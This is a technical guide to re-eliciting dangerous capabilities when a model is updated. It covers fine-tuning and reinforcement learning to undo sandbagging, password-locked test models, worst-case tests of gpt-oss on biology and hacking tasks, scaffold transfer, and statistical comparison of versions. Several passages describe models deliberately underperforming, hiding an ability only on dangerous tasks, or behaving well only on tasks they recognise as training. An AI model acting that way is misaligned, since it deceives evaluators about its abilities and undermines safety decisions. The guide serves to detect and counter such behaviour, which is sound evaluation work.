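Fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective method in the contest. For each test, the team that Taylor and colleagues observed repeatedly trained the model on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one of the tasks. The team kept the version from the stage of training with the largest gain, and also checked whether training on one kind of task would improve performance on another.

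| Method | Model that underperformed on many tasks | Model that underperformed only on hacking challenges | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Small gains | Gain of 8 points on the challenges | Gains of similar size or larger |
| Anti-refusal training | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| One demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery | Full recovery, with a gain of 35 points | Some gains, such as 10 points on GPQA Diamond |
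| One demonstration of another task | Strong gains on most tasks | No gain on the challenges | Some gains |

The last row matters for dangerous abilities, where evaluators may be unwilling or unable to write a correct demonstration. Training v2 on harmless tasks instead may not remove sandbagging on dangerous ones. It worked with the model that underperformed broadly, where a demonstration on science questions raised the score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. But training the selective model on a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7 points and did not change its hacking score. A model with a reason to hide a dangerous ability might well hide only that ability.

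Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score beyond its hidden ability. The selective model gained 35 points from one demonstration, though its password raised its score by only 13. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the transcript. Choosing the best stage of training by its score on the test inflates the result further. This didn't matter to the contest's organizers, who wanted to know whether hidden ability would come back, but an elicited score should come from tasks where repeating the demonstrated moves doesn't help.

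Even with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified only two of the five correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

To fine-tune a model, an evaluator needs its weights, or permission to fine-tune through the provider, and a source of correct solutions. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no such solutions. Taylor and colleagues point out that examples written by a different model may also disrupt the style of reasoning that a reasoning model has learned. Wallace and colleagues saw no benefit when they fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking transcripts from a stronger OpenAI model, even after asking gpt-oss to rephrase them. If fine-tuning doesn't raise a model's score, the reason may therefore be unsuitable examples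 rather than a lack of capability.

### Reinforcement learning and worst-case tests

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks and a reliable way to score the model's attempts, but no demonstrations. It suits tasks such as breaking into a test network, where a program can check for success. It is the most expensive of the methods and requires either the weights or a provider that offers this kind of training. It is warranted when the threat model involves skilled people who can change the weights, including those who steal or legally download them.

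The gpt-oss study is a detailed public example of such a test. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had machine learning expertise and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, and who could collect specialist data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took the adversary's role themselves, using the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained the model to answer specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition hacking challenges and tested it on harder ones that they had left out of training.

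The fine-tuned model's biology scores rose substantially on several tests, mostly because it stopped refusing and learned to use the browser better. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that weakness. Overall it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field.

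In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches, which have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues think the specialist training added so little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent. The method should help more with a v2 that has had less of that general training.

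Choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step improved the model's performance only slightly. With unlimited retries, the model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to succeed on 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

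These results are not an upper bound on what the model can do. The training data were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. They found, however, that o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this filtering, scored about the same on biology after anti-refusal training, so restoring the documents might not help much.

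The comparison with other models is also out of date. In 2025 OpenAI could point out that, on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got as far through *The Last Ones* as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. A developer that updates an open-weight model can't rely on the reassuring cyber result from gpt-oss and has to repeat the worst-case training on the new weights.

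Reinforcement learning can still fail if the model withholds good attempts, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model might also perform well on tasks it recognizes as training but keep underperforming elsewhere. When correct demonstrations exist, it is therefore safer to fine-tune on some of them before reinforcement learning.

### Matching methods to threat models

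Members of the public can't change the weights, but they can find jailbreaks, download scaffolds and pay for tokens. An evaluator who tests the released version with its refusals intact, in the simplest harness and on a small budget, has tested less than an ordinary customer could try. Customers with permission to fine-tune can also train the model on their own examples. An evaluator who claims that the model is unable to do a task can't rely on the provider to screen those examples.

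Anyone with the weights can combine every elicitation method, with no deadline. When the weights are open, the developer cannot be certain that any safety margin will cover later techniques, because it cannot take the model back.

If v2 might be hiding an ability, the evaluator may have to fine-tune it even when no attacker could. Methods that disturb the model's internal processing can supplement this training. Taylor and colleagues added random noise to the weights, which raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they were not. That difference is too small to rely on. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports better results from switching off selected attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another. This recovered some of the suppressed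 performance in all four models tested and lowered their accuracy when answering honestly by at most 1.25 points. However, the researchers selected the heads by comparing each model's activity when told to answer honestly with its activity when told to underperform. Real sandbagging might not resemble this instructed behavior.

The minimum in each row of the table is a judgment based on this evidence, not an established standard.

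| Threat model | Minimum methods | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public users with a chat window or API | A helpful-only variant of v2, with prompts and a scaffold adapted to it, and as many tokens and checked attempts as a determined user could buy | Jailbreaks can remove refusals, and larger budgets require money but little skill |
| Customers who can fine-tune | All of the above, plus fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the dangerous task, and reinforcement learning if the provider offers it | Customers can supply training examples that the provider's screening may miss |
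| People with stolen or open weights | All of the above, plus reinforcement learning on the dangerous task and related practice tasks, at the adversary's level of spending and with a margin for later methods | Skilled adversaries can combine every method and keep trying for years |
| A model that may hide ability | The methods for whichever adversary applies, plus fine-tuning on correct demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, or reinforcement learning with a reliable score if nobody can write them | Prompting, anti-refusal training and training on other tasks each failed on at least one sandbagging model in the tests by Taylor and colleagues |

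## Carrying out the elicitation again, step by step

A team that has elicited v1 thoroughly already has tasks, scoring code, prompts, a scaffold and hundreds of transcripts, which record everything an agent read, wrote and did in a run. Running v2 in the same setup is the quickest test, but the team chose that setup because it suited v1, and v2 may do best in a different one.

METR published a fuller procedure in March 2024, in guidelines for elicitation and an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting on its own. METR had not yet run a full evaluation using the guidelines then, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It labeled the whole collection METR v0.1.

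Later guidance adds detail but still relies on this work for agents. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which advises outside evaluators. The advice builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the American standards institute, NIST, and mainly covers tests that a program can score. It refers evaluators of agents to METR's protocol, among other documents.

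### What to keep from the old record

The team first has to confirm which version it has received, because even a near-final version can perform differently from the final one. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that, given 12 attempts at each challenge, a near-final version of the reasoning model o1-preview solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, while the final version solved 43.0%. A team that receives an early copy should plan to repeat at least part of the work on the released version.

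It can then sort the old materials.

| Material from v1 | Use with v2 | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reuse | Files and online services still work, and v2 did not see the solutions in training |
| Scoring code | Reuse | It gives v1's saved answers the same scores as before, and it can read v2's answers |
| Failure log | Reuse as a list of problems to look for | v2 may fail in ways that v1 never did |
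| Prompts and worked examples | Starting point | They beat a plain prompt on practice tasks |
| Scaffold | Starting point | Which parts fix general problems with tools, and which correct v1's habits |
| Reasoning effort, token limits and sampling settings, which control randomness | Starting point | Whether higher or lower values work better |
| Fine-tuning data and settings | Starting point | The demonstrations are better than v2's own answers |

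A task can go out of date even if its text stays the same, because v2's training data may include solutions that people posted online after the test of v1. METR advises evaluators to exclude a task only if they have specific evidence of memorization, such as long word-for-word quotation from a known solution. A surprisingly high score is not enough, since v2 may be better at the task.

The team could also fit what it builds for v2 to the old test tasks without meaning to. Under METR's procedure, someone reads every test run that fell short of the maximum score, so the team knows those tasks well by the end of the work on v1. The safest course is to use the old test tasks for practice and write new ones for the final test. If v1 is still available, the team can run it on the new tasks as well. If not, the team can hold back some of the old test tasks and report the results on them separately.

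NAAIMES recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets: two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It lists tuning on the final set among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are a rule of thumb and can leave too few tasks for the final test. For example, 100 tasks might be split into 4, 72 and 24. If v2 solved half of the 24 in one run each, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points. It is better to decide first how many test tasks the claim needs, then divide the rest between exploration and tuning.

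### How well old prompts and scaffolds transfer

Current elicitation methods are often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Results from 2026 are more mixed, partly because some studies compare an inherited scaffold with a plain one, while others compare it with a scaffold built for the new model.

Inherited scaffolds often beat plain ones. *MemoHarness* (2026) took a scaffold that a program had refined with GPT-5.3-Codex and gave it to six other models. All six improved on a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a scaffold refined with GPT-5.4 also helped in all five other model settings tested. Within the same model family, however, it gained 7.3 points at the reasoning effort used to refine it and only 2.3 points at the settings just above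 and below. An update could also remove much of a scaffold's benefit, since a change of reasoning effort alone removed about two thirds of it here.

*Harness^2* (2026) includes a case closer to an ordinary update. A scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the scores of that model's successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, by 0.3 points on programming and 6.4 on office work. The same scaffold raised the programming score of an unrelated model, GLM-5, by 17.3 points. The successor may have needed less help from a scaffold, or a different kind of help.

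*VERSE* (2026), however, reports that ten scaffolds refined for one model gave almost no benefit on average when another model used them unchanged. It suggests this is because fixes for one model's habits did not carry over, unlike fixes for mistakes that many models make, such as wrong quotation marks in a command. *ExpHarness* (2026) found that transferred scaffolds generally did worse than one trained for the target model, though the gap was smaller in some cases.

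Prompts show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for chess puzzles on one model and tried them on others. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, so a prompt's origin is a poor reason to discard it. An update can also change how a model interprets the same prompt. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes a warning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide that old prompts might not work immediately because the new model followed explicit instructions more closely and was less likely to infer unstated rules.

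The choice of scaffold can even reverse the apparent effect of an update. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested two successive Anthropic models on long office tasks in several languages:

| Model | In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold | In Codex, OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% | 69.8% |

The newer model is better in both scaffolds. But a team that tested Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and Opus 4.8 only in Codex would have recorded a 10-point drop.

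So v1's setup should be one of the candidates for v2. The team can compare it on the practice tasks with a plain setup and with a version that keeps the general repairs to tools but drops the instructions written to correct v1's habits. The scoring has to stay the same for v1 and v2. NAAIMES likewise says that evaluators should always judge outputs by the same criteria, but may prompt each model differently when measuring what it is capable of.

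### Basic elicitation and practice tasks

METR's procedure begins with basic elicitation. The team fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, use tools and work as an agent, unless the developer has already trained it to do so. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and continue long tasks when the text no longer fits in its context window. The team uses whichever of the available fine-tuned variants or scaffolds performs best.

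METR adds a check that the new model is not noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions, using the required tool format and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. This check is particularly useful after an update. If v1 almost always produced valid tool commands and v2 often does not, the team should fix this before drawing any conclusion from v2's scores on dangerous tasks.

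The next step is to run the model a few times on the exploration tasks to catch faults early. One possible fault is a degraded copy of the model. For example, the company running it may have stored its weights at lower precision to save memory, or allowed it less text than the developer does. NAAIMES recommends comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating any large difference.

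The team then works through the practice tasks, which METR calls the dev set. It runs v2, reads the transcripts, finds the most important causes of failure, tries to fix them and runs v2 again. METR lets the team stop once it has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the team can stop after dealing with every spurious failure and the five most important other types.

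Reading transcripts takes a lot of work. A language model can search them for refusals or signs of cheating, but NAAIMES advises checking a sample of its judgments against human judgments. A search built from v1's failure log will miss any new kind of failure, so people should read a fair number of v2's runs before they automate the search. They should report any run in which v2's output mentions that it may be in a test, though v2 may also have recognized the test in runs without such a mention.

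For each change, the team needs to record what it changed, why, and how the score moved. AISI's researchers also report unsuccessful experiments to each other so that colleagues do not repeat them. The team's record will be the starting point for v3.

### Three kinds of failure

METR sorts failures by how easily further elicitation could remove them, and each kind gets different treatment.

| Kind | How to recognize it | METR's example | Treatment in the final test |
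|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it on nearly all tasks | The agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun, repair that point and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | It has no obvious fix, and the model may not easily learn the skill | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix it on practice tasks |
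| Tradeoff | It has an easy fix for this task that could cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or leave it as a failure after reasonable work on practice tasks |

Some spurious failures are software bugs, and others come from missing information, such as today's date, that one standard paragraph in every prompt could supply. The hardest to judge come from the model's habits. METR gives three signs that such a habit is spurious: an attentive person without expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, a language model could learn to identify it accurately, and it recurs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a spurious habit. If its estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the problem is probably real.

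METR's term "real failure" is slightly misleading because it includes failures that a better scaffold would prevent, if that scaffold would take a lot of work to design. A real failure is therefore one that the evaluators could not readily fix, which does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability.

Evaluators also have considerable freedom in how they sort failures. They will overestimate the model if they call too many failures spurious and underestimate it if they call too few, and a developer who wants to claim inability has an incentive to call too few. METR's remedy is to have a third party read the transcripts of the final test and confirm that every run scored as a failure has a written explanation and a legitimate place in the scheme. Having two people sort the same sample independently would also show how far the result depends on who does the sorting.

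### One failed run

Suppose v1 and v2 each have to gain administrator access to a practice server. v1 tries whatever looks promising. On one practice task, v2 finds a weakness in the login page, writes a plan for using it, and asks whether to go ahead. Nobody is there to answer, and the scaffold treats the message as the end of the run, so the scoring code records a zero.

The old failure log has no entry for stopping to ask permission, because v1 never did it. METR's list of spurious failures includes waiting for confirmation or approval. The case also shows the usual signs of a spurious failure: a reader can see what went wrong in the transcript without knowing about hacking, and v2 stops in the same way on many tasks. Of 120 practice runs, v2 ends 31 with a request for permission and solves 26.

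The team adds two sentences to every prompt, stating that no user is available and that the agent has permission to complete the task inside the test network. Now v2 asks for permission in only 2 of 120 runs and solves 38, raising its score from 22% to 32%. Most of the runs that used to stop early now continue but fail for other reasons, which the early stops had hidden.

In the final test, v2 still stops during one run to request permission. The team can send a fixed reply, "You may proceed", which contains no hint about the solution. The model then continues, but its approach rests on a mistake about how the server checks passwords, and it repeats that approach until it runs out of tokens. If the team has already tried and failed to correct this mistake on practice tasks, the run counts as a real failure, and its score, still zero, is now evidence about v2's skill.

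METR would also have allowed the team to count the interrupted run as a success. That is a cautious choice when only a few runs are interrupted, but it can greatly exaggerate a score when many are. In *CoTrace* (2026), a fine-tuned model in an unsuitable scaffold solved 24.7% of the 300 programming problems in SWE-bench Lite and stopped without submitting any code in 155 runs. Counting those 155 runs as successes would have raised its score to about 76%. In a scaffold adapted to the model, only 64 runs ended without a submission, and it solved 35.0%. The adapted scaffold produced 91 more submissions, but only about 31 more correct ones. When many runs are interrupted, repairing and continuing them is worth the extra work.

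If v2 kept asking after receiving permission, the request might instead be a polite refusal, and the team should test a helpful-only variant. If the new sentences made v2 so hasty on other tasks that it deleted files it needed, the failure would be a tradeoff, because fixing it had caused a new problem. The team might then give the permission only on tasks where no action could destroy anything important.

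### The final test

Once tuning is finished, the team runs v2 on the unseen tasks and reads every run that scored below the maximum. It repairs spurious failures and any other types of failure it had decided in advance to repair. It leaves the rest alone, even if someone now has a good idea for fixing them, because designing a repair for a test task would make that task part of the practice set.

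METR lists several patterns that should prompt a second look:

- Low success on easy tasks suggests that something is wrong with the elicitation.
- Success on very hard tasks, when v2 fails easier ones, may come from a lucky guess or an unintended shortcut.
- Scores that vary widely between runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes.
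- A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the team has fitted its prompts or scaffold too closely to the practice tasks.

When evaluators suspect a close fit, METR recommends that they also run a less heavily tuned agent on the test tasks. If that agent does better, the tuning has lowered the score and v2 can do more than the main result suggests.

Evaluators may also find false successes, for example when a bug makes the scoring code accept a wrong answer. METR is stricter about correcting these, because an evaluator could lower a worrying score by declaring many successes false. It would change and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it much easier than the original human testers did. If excluding or repeating runs reduces the total score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming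 the evaluation.

### Checks on the procedure itself

A low score for v2 could mean that either v2 or the team's procedure is weak. METR suggests applying the whole procedure to a reference model and checking whether the score matches reasonable expectations. After an update, v1 is the obvious choice because its elicited score is already on record. If that score was 38% and the new procedure gives v1 about the same on comparable tasks, the procedure has passed a basic test. A result of 25% would point to a fault in the new setup, which might also be lowering v2's score. A result of 52% would mean the original evaluation had underestimated v1, and the developer would have to reconsider the old inability claim regardless of what v2 can do.

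This check can't show whether the procedure would overcome deliberate underperformance, because v1 may never have underperformed on purpose. To test that, METR suggests using a password-locked model. One group trains a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, and the evaluators run their entire procedure without the password. Ideally, the lock makes no difference to the final score. If the model scores 60% with the password and 22% by default, and the evaluators reach 51%, they have recovered (51 − 22) / (60 − 22), or about 76%, of the hidden performance.

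v2's score divided by 0.76 is not a reliable estimate of its true ability, because v2 may have nothing hidden or may hide it in a way that is harder to undo. The check reveals a bad procedure more reliably than it confirms a good one. A team that recovers only a tenth of an ability it knows is there has little reason to trust its low score for v2. METR did not make this check a firm requirement in 2024, but it is more important now if the safety argument has to rule out sandbagging.

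The third check is to ask another team to beat the result. METR proposed this to test the evaluators' declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. The second team needs the same version, the same practice tasks and enough time to try something different. It may learn more if it works for a while before seeing the first team's prompts, since those would steer it towards the same ideas. Both teams' final agents should then run on test tasks that neither team has used for tuning.

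If the second team quickly gains 15 points by giving v2 a better way to take notes, the first team stopped too early. If it gains nothing, the case for the original score is stronger, though both teams may have overlooked the same method. METR also recommends comparing the evaluators' predictions with what people later achieve with the model, which is a slower check.

### When to stop

Elicitation has no natural end. METR's example protocol offers a practical test: could another team "rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?" The word "predictably" matters because METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. Evaluators can leave that possibility open, but they must declare that they know of no approach that would reliably bring a large improvement.

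METR designed the protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The protocol also sets a minimum computation budget of twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the agent should be allowed at least $1,600 of computation. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each, far less than that, although many of the tasks were shorter.

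Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in April 2025, want a score that reflects what a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. A conservative rule would be to put in more effort than the bad actor would, after adjusting for quality, but they think this is probably too cautious and a poor use of resources that could improve safety in other ways. They conclude that how much effort is appropriate "remains an open question".

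The two approaches can give different answers. A skilled team may run out of promising ideas after three weeks, even though the threat model includes people with stolen weights who can keep working for years. Another team may have put in far more effort than any lone amateur could while its score is still rising by several points a week. To claim that a model is unable to do something, a team needs to have matched its effort to the threat model and have no obvious improvements left to make. Cost can be a good reason to end elicitation early, but the team should then make a more modest claim.

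The team can judge whether obvious improvements remain by checking how much its latest changes raised the practice score and what causes the remaining failures. A score that has stopped rising is weak evidence that none remain if half of the failed runs ended in refusals or broken tool commands. It is better evidence if nearly all the remaining failures are real failures at the task that the team tried several times to fix.

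METR faced this situation when it tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. According to OpenAI, METR received an early version of o1-preview on August 26 and the later version on September 3, and testing ended on September 9. METR had two weeks with the early version and six days with the later one.

In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than publicly available models. It struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, although it seemed better than those models at planning and at writing code in one step. METR then adapted the scaffold to o1-preview by having it advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model, had in the basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

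A team that had kept its old scaffold would have concluded that o1-preview was a weaker agent than models already on the market. METR had changed its scaffold, but it still could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. A little work on the scaffold had greatly improved performance, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limitations. METR believed that more computation or a small amount of fine-tuning would further improve the models' performance.

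The work was unfinished by METR's own stopping question, because another team probably could have improved the score quickly, and METR could name the likely methods. The result therefore could not support a claim that the model lacked the ability. Six more days with the same scaffold would not have changed that unless METR had spent them on the failures it already knew how to fix.

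## Comparing the elicited scores of the two versions

When the team finishes eliciting v2, it has a new score and usually an older one for v1. If the team learned better elicitation methods in between, the difference between the two scores is misleading because it includes the team's progress as well as the model's.

### Equal effort instead of equal prompts

An evaluator could keep that progress out of the comparison by giving both versions the same prompt in the same scaffold. This test is easy to specify and repeat, but it measures only s(v2, p) − s(v1, p) for a single procedure p. If p suits one version better, the result can be wrong in size or even in direction.

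*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) ranked five models on eight datasets, first with a shared prompt and then with instructions that a program tuned for each model separately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a large commercial model led with the shared prompt, but an open model with 8 billion weights led after tuning. Kendall's tau between the shared-prompt and tuned rankings averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

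That average is rough because five models make only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers tau by 0.2. Sadjoli and colleagues also did not repeat the tuning to see how much its results varied. The models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Tuning made some models worse on some tasks, although the highest score rose on every dataset.

Scaffolds can have the same effect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one scaffold. On GAIA, a test for AI assistants, switching from the general scaffold to a specialized one raised some models' scores and lowered others'. On a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialized scaffold consistently raised scores. They call the work a first pass, and an AI model did the data analysis under their guidance. To measure maximum capability, they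 recommend running each model in several scaffolds and taking the best result.

Specialized scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) measured Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds. But an evaluator can only find out whether a specialized scaffold helps by trying it.

A fairer comparison gives v1 and v2 the same budget of hours, computation, data and access, and the same number of checked attempts, since pass@k depends on k. Within that budget, each version can have its own prompt, scaffold and way of using tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on all five of their main benchmarks, but the newer models generally gained less from it. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts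 than with one long attempt. Requiring every version to make ten short attempts could therefore hide part of an improvement.

Equal effort is harder to verify than equal prompts. In its 2024 experiment, METR tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with scaffolds developed mostly on GPT-4, so both models had the same methods, but more of the effort had gone into GPT-4. Comparing hours spent is also imperfect, because a team works faster the second time. The team should log the time it spends on each version and what it tries, so that others can judge whether the comparison was fair.

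### A grid of versions and methods

In an invented example, a safety case claims that a model's success rate on one kind of intrusion task stays below 25%. The team runs each version once on each of 200 test tasks under each method. Nobody who read v1's original test transcripts worked on v2, so the tasks still count as unseen.

By default, both versions solve 8 tasks, which may only reflect a floor effect. The team already has an elicited score of 30 for v1. It runs v1's old methods on v2 and gets 28. It then tries new methods on v2, with a better scaffold and new training examples, and gets 52. Finally, it applies the new methods to v1, spends the same number of hours adapting them, and gets 40.

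| Method | v1: tasks solved (95% interval) | v2: tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 8 (2.0–7.7%) | 8 (2.0–7.7%) |
| Old elicitation methods | 30 (10.7–20.6%) | 28 (9.9–19.5%) |
| New elicitation methods | 40 (15.0–26.1%) | 52 (20.4–32.5%) |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions. If a version solves a share q of n tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

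[q + z²/(2n) ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The elicited score on file for v1 was 15%, and the updated version scores 26%, a rise of 11 points. The new methods raise v1 from 15% to 20%, so 5 of those points come from better elicitation. The other 6 are the difference between the two versions under the new methods. Without the last run on v1, the team would probably have attributed all 11 points to the update.

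This split depends on the order of the steps. With the old methods, v2 scores 1 point below v1, and the new methods then add 12, so this order credits elicitation with the entire rise. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the new methods help v2 much more than they help v1. The 5-and-6 split is the better answer here because an inability claim depends on the best score for each version. The old methods had been tuned to v1, so they were not a fair test of v2.

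Adapting the new methods to v1 matters for the same reason. If the team had copied v2's final prompts, v1 might have solved only 34 tasks, and the update would have appeared to add 9 points instead of 6. If the developer has withdrawn v1, the team can't test it with the new methods and so can't tell how much of the 11 points came from the update.

### The claim fails for both versions

When a safety case needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold and the 95% interval includes that threshold, METR says the evaluator must either collect more runs or treat the model as above it.

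By this rule, the claim fails for both versions. The score for v2 is 26%, which is above the limit. The score for v1 is below the limit at 20%, but its interval now reaches 26.1%. Even a one-sided 95% upper bound, which ignores the possibility that the true rate is lower, is above the limit at 25.04%.

Neither result proves that a true success rate is above 25%, but the developer claimed it was below 25% and no longer has the evidence to support that. v1 itself has not changed since the old safety case, where its interval ended at 20.6%, well below 25%. That interval accounted for chance in which tasks the test included, but not for the possibility that evaluators would later find a better method.

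The usual 95% confidence level is a convention. METR says more confidence may be appropriate where the potential for catastrophe is high, but it expects most of the uncertainty to be about whether the threshold is in the right place. Narrowing the interval from 26.1% to 24.9% would achieve little if an attacker could do serious harm with a model that succeeds 15% of the time.

### Testing the 6 points

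To judge whether the update itself made a difference, the team can compare the two versions task by task under the new methods.

| | v1 solved it | v1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| v2 solved it | 28 | 24 |
| v2 failed | 12 | 136 |

On 164 tasks, both versions had the same result, which does not help to tell them apart. The other 36 are informative. If the versions were equally able, each of these tasks would be as likely to favor v1 as v2, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test asks how often 36 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 12:

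p = 2 × P(at most 12 heads in 36 tosses) ≈ 0.065

If the two versions were equally able, a split this uneven would occur in about one comparison in 15. By the usual 5% standard, the team has not shown that the update raised the score. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 0 to 12 points.

Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. An unpaired comparison of 52 out of 200 with 40 out of 200 gives p ≈ 0.15. It treats variation in task difficulty as noise, although both versions attempted the same tasks.

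The choice of formula matters in a case this close. A common approximation to McNemar's test divides (24 − 12)² by 36, which gives 4 and a p-value of about 0.046. A team could choose its formula to make the result significant or not, so it should name the test before it sees the results.

The claim no longer holds, because an attacker with v2 can reach 26% whether the update or the new scaffold produced the gain. The cause still matters for other decisions. If the gain came mostly from elicitation, the developer may have underestimated any older model it tested with the old methods. If it came from the update, the developer has learned something about what that kind of training does.

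### Choosing the winner on the test tasks

The paired test assumes that the team chose its methods on separate practice tasks. Suppose instead that the team runs v1 with one prompt on the 200 test tasks, runs v2 with 20 prompts, and keeps v2's best score. Even if both versions have a 20% chance of success with every prompt, v2 will appear to lead by about 5 points if the errors are independent. In practice the lead is usually smaller, because all the prompts are run on the same tasks.

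In a safety case, an inflated score for v2 errs on the side of caution. Inflating only v1's score is worse because it can hide a real gain. This can happen if the old team picked v1's best prompt using the test tasks, while the new team tested v2 on tasks it hadn't used to choose a prompt. Giving both versions 20 prompts makes the comparison fairer, but both scores are still too high when compared with the 25% threshold. Running each version's chosen prompt on fresh tasks removes the inflation from both scores.

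### Looking again until the result is good enough

The result for v1 narrowly missed the 25% threshold. If the success rate stayed at 20%, about 290 tasks would bring the upper limit below 25%, so 90 more tasks might be enough to support the claim.

Collecting more data after a close result is reasonable, but the analysis has to account for the extra chance to get a favorable result. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly at the 25% threshold. A team that tests it once has about a 2.5% chance of getting a 95% interval entirely below the threshold. If the team checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first such interval, the chance is about 7%.

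METR allows evaluators to keep adding runs but requires a correction for early stopping. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of planned looks at the results. With two looks, the team would use a 97.5% interval each time and would need about 380 tasks for a 20% score to pass. Without a correction, adding tasks only when the result is unwelcome biases the outcome toward the one the team wants.

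### Differences between runs of the same version

Much of the 24-to-12 split could be random. Suppose a version solves 60 of the 200 tasks half the time, and always solves or always fails the rest. Two runs of that version would disagree on about 30 tasks. The team therefore can't treat the 24 tasks that only v2 solved as a list of new abilities.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may not make results consistent between runs. In METR's experience, success can vary widely even at a temperature of zero, which also seemed to reduce performance. The team would do better to run each version five times on every task and then compare average success rates task by task.

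Repeated runs can also show whether a newer model solves more tasks or solves them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, and separately measured how reliably it solved those tasks. Across five benchmarks and a set of hacking challenges, newer models generally had more tasks within reach, and they were more reliable on all but the medical benchmark. Greater reliability matters most to an attacker who gets a single try, while a gain in reach matters even to one with unlimited attempts.

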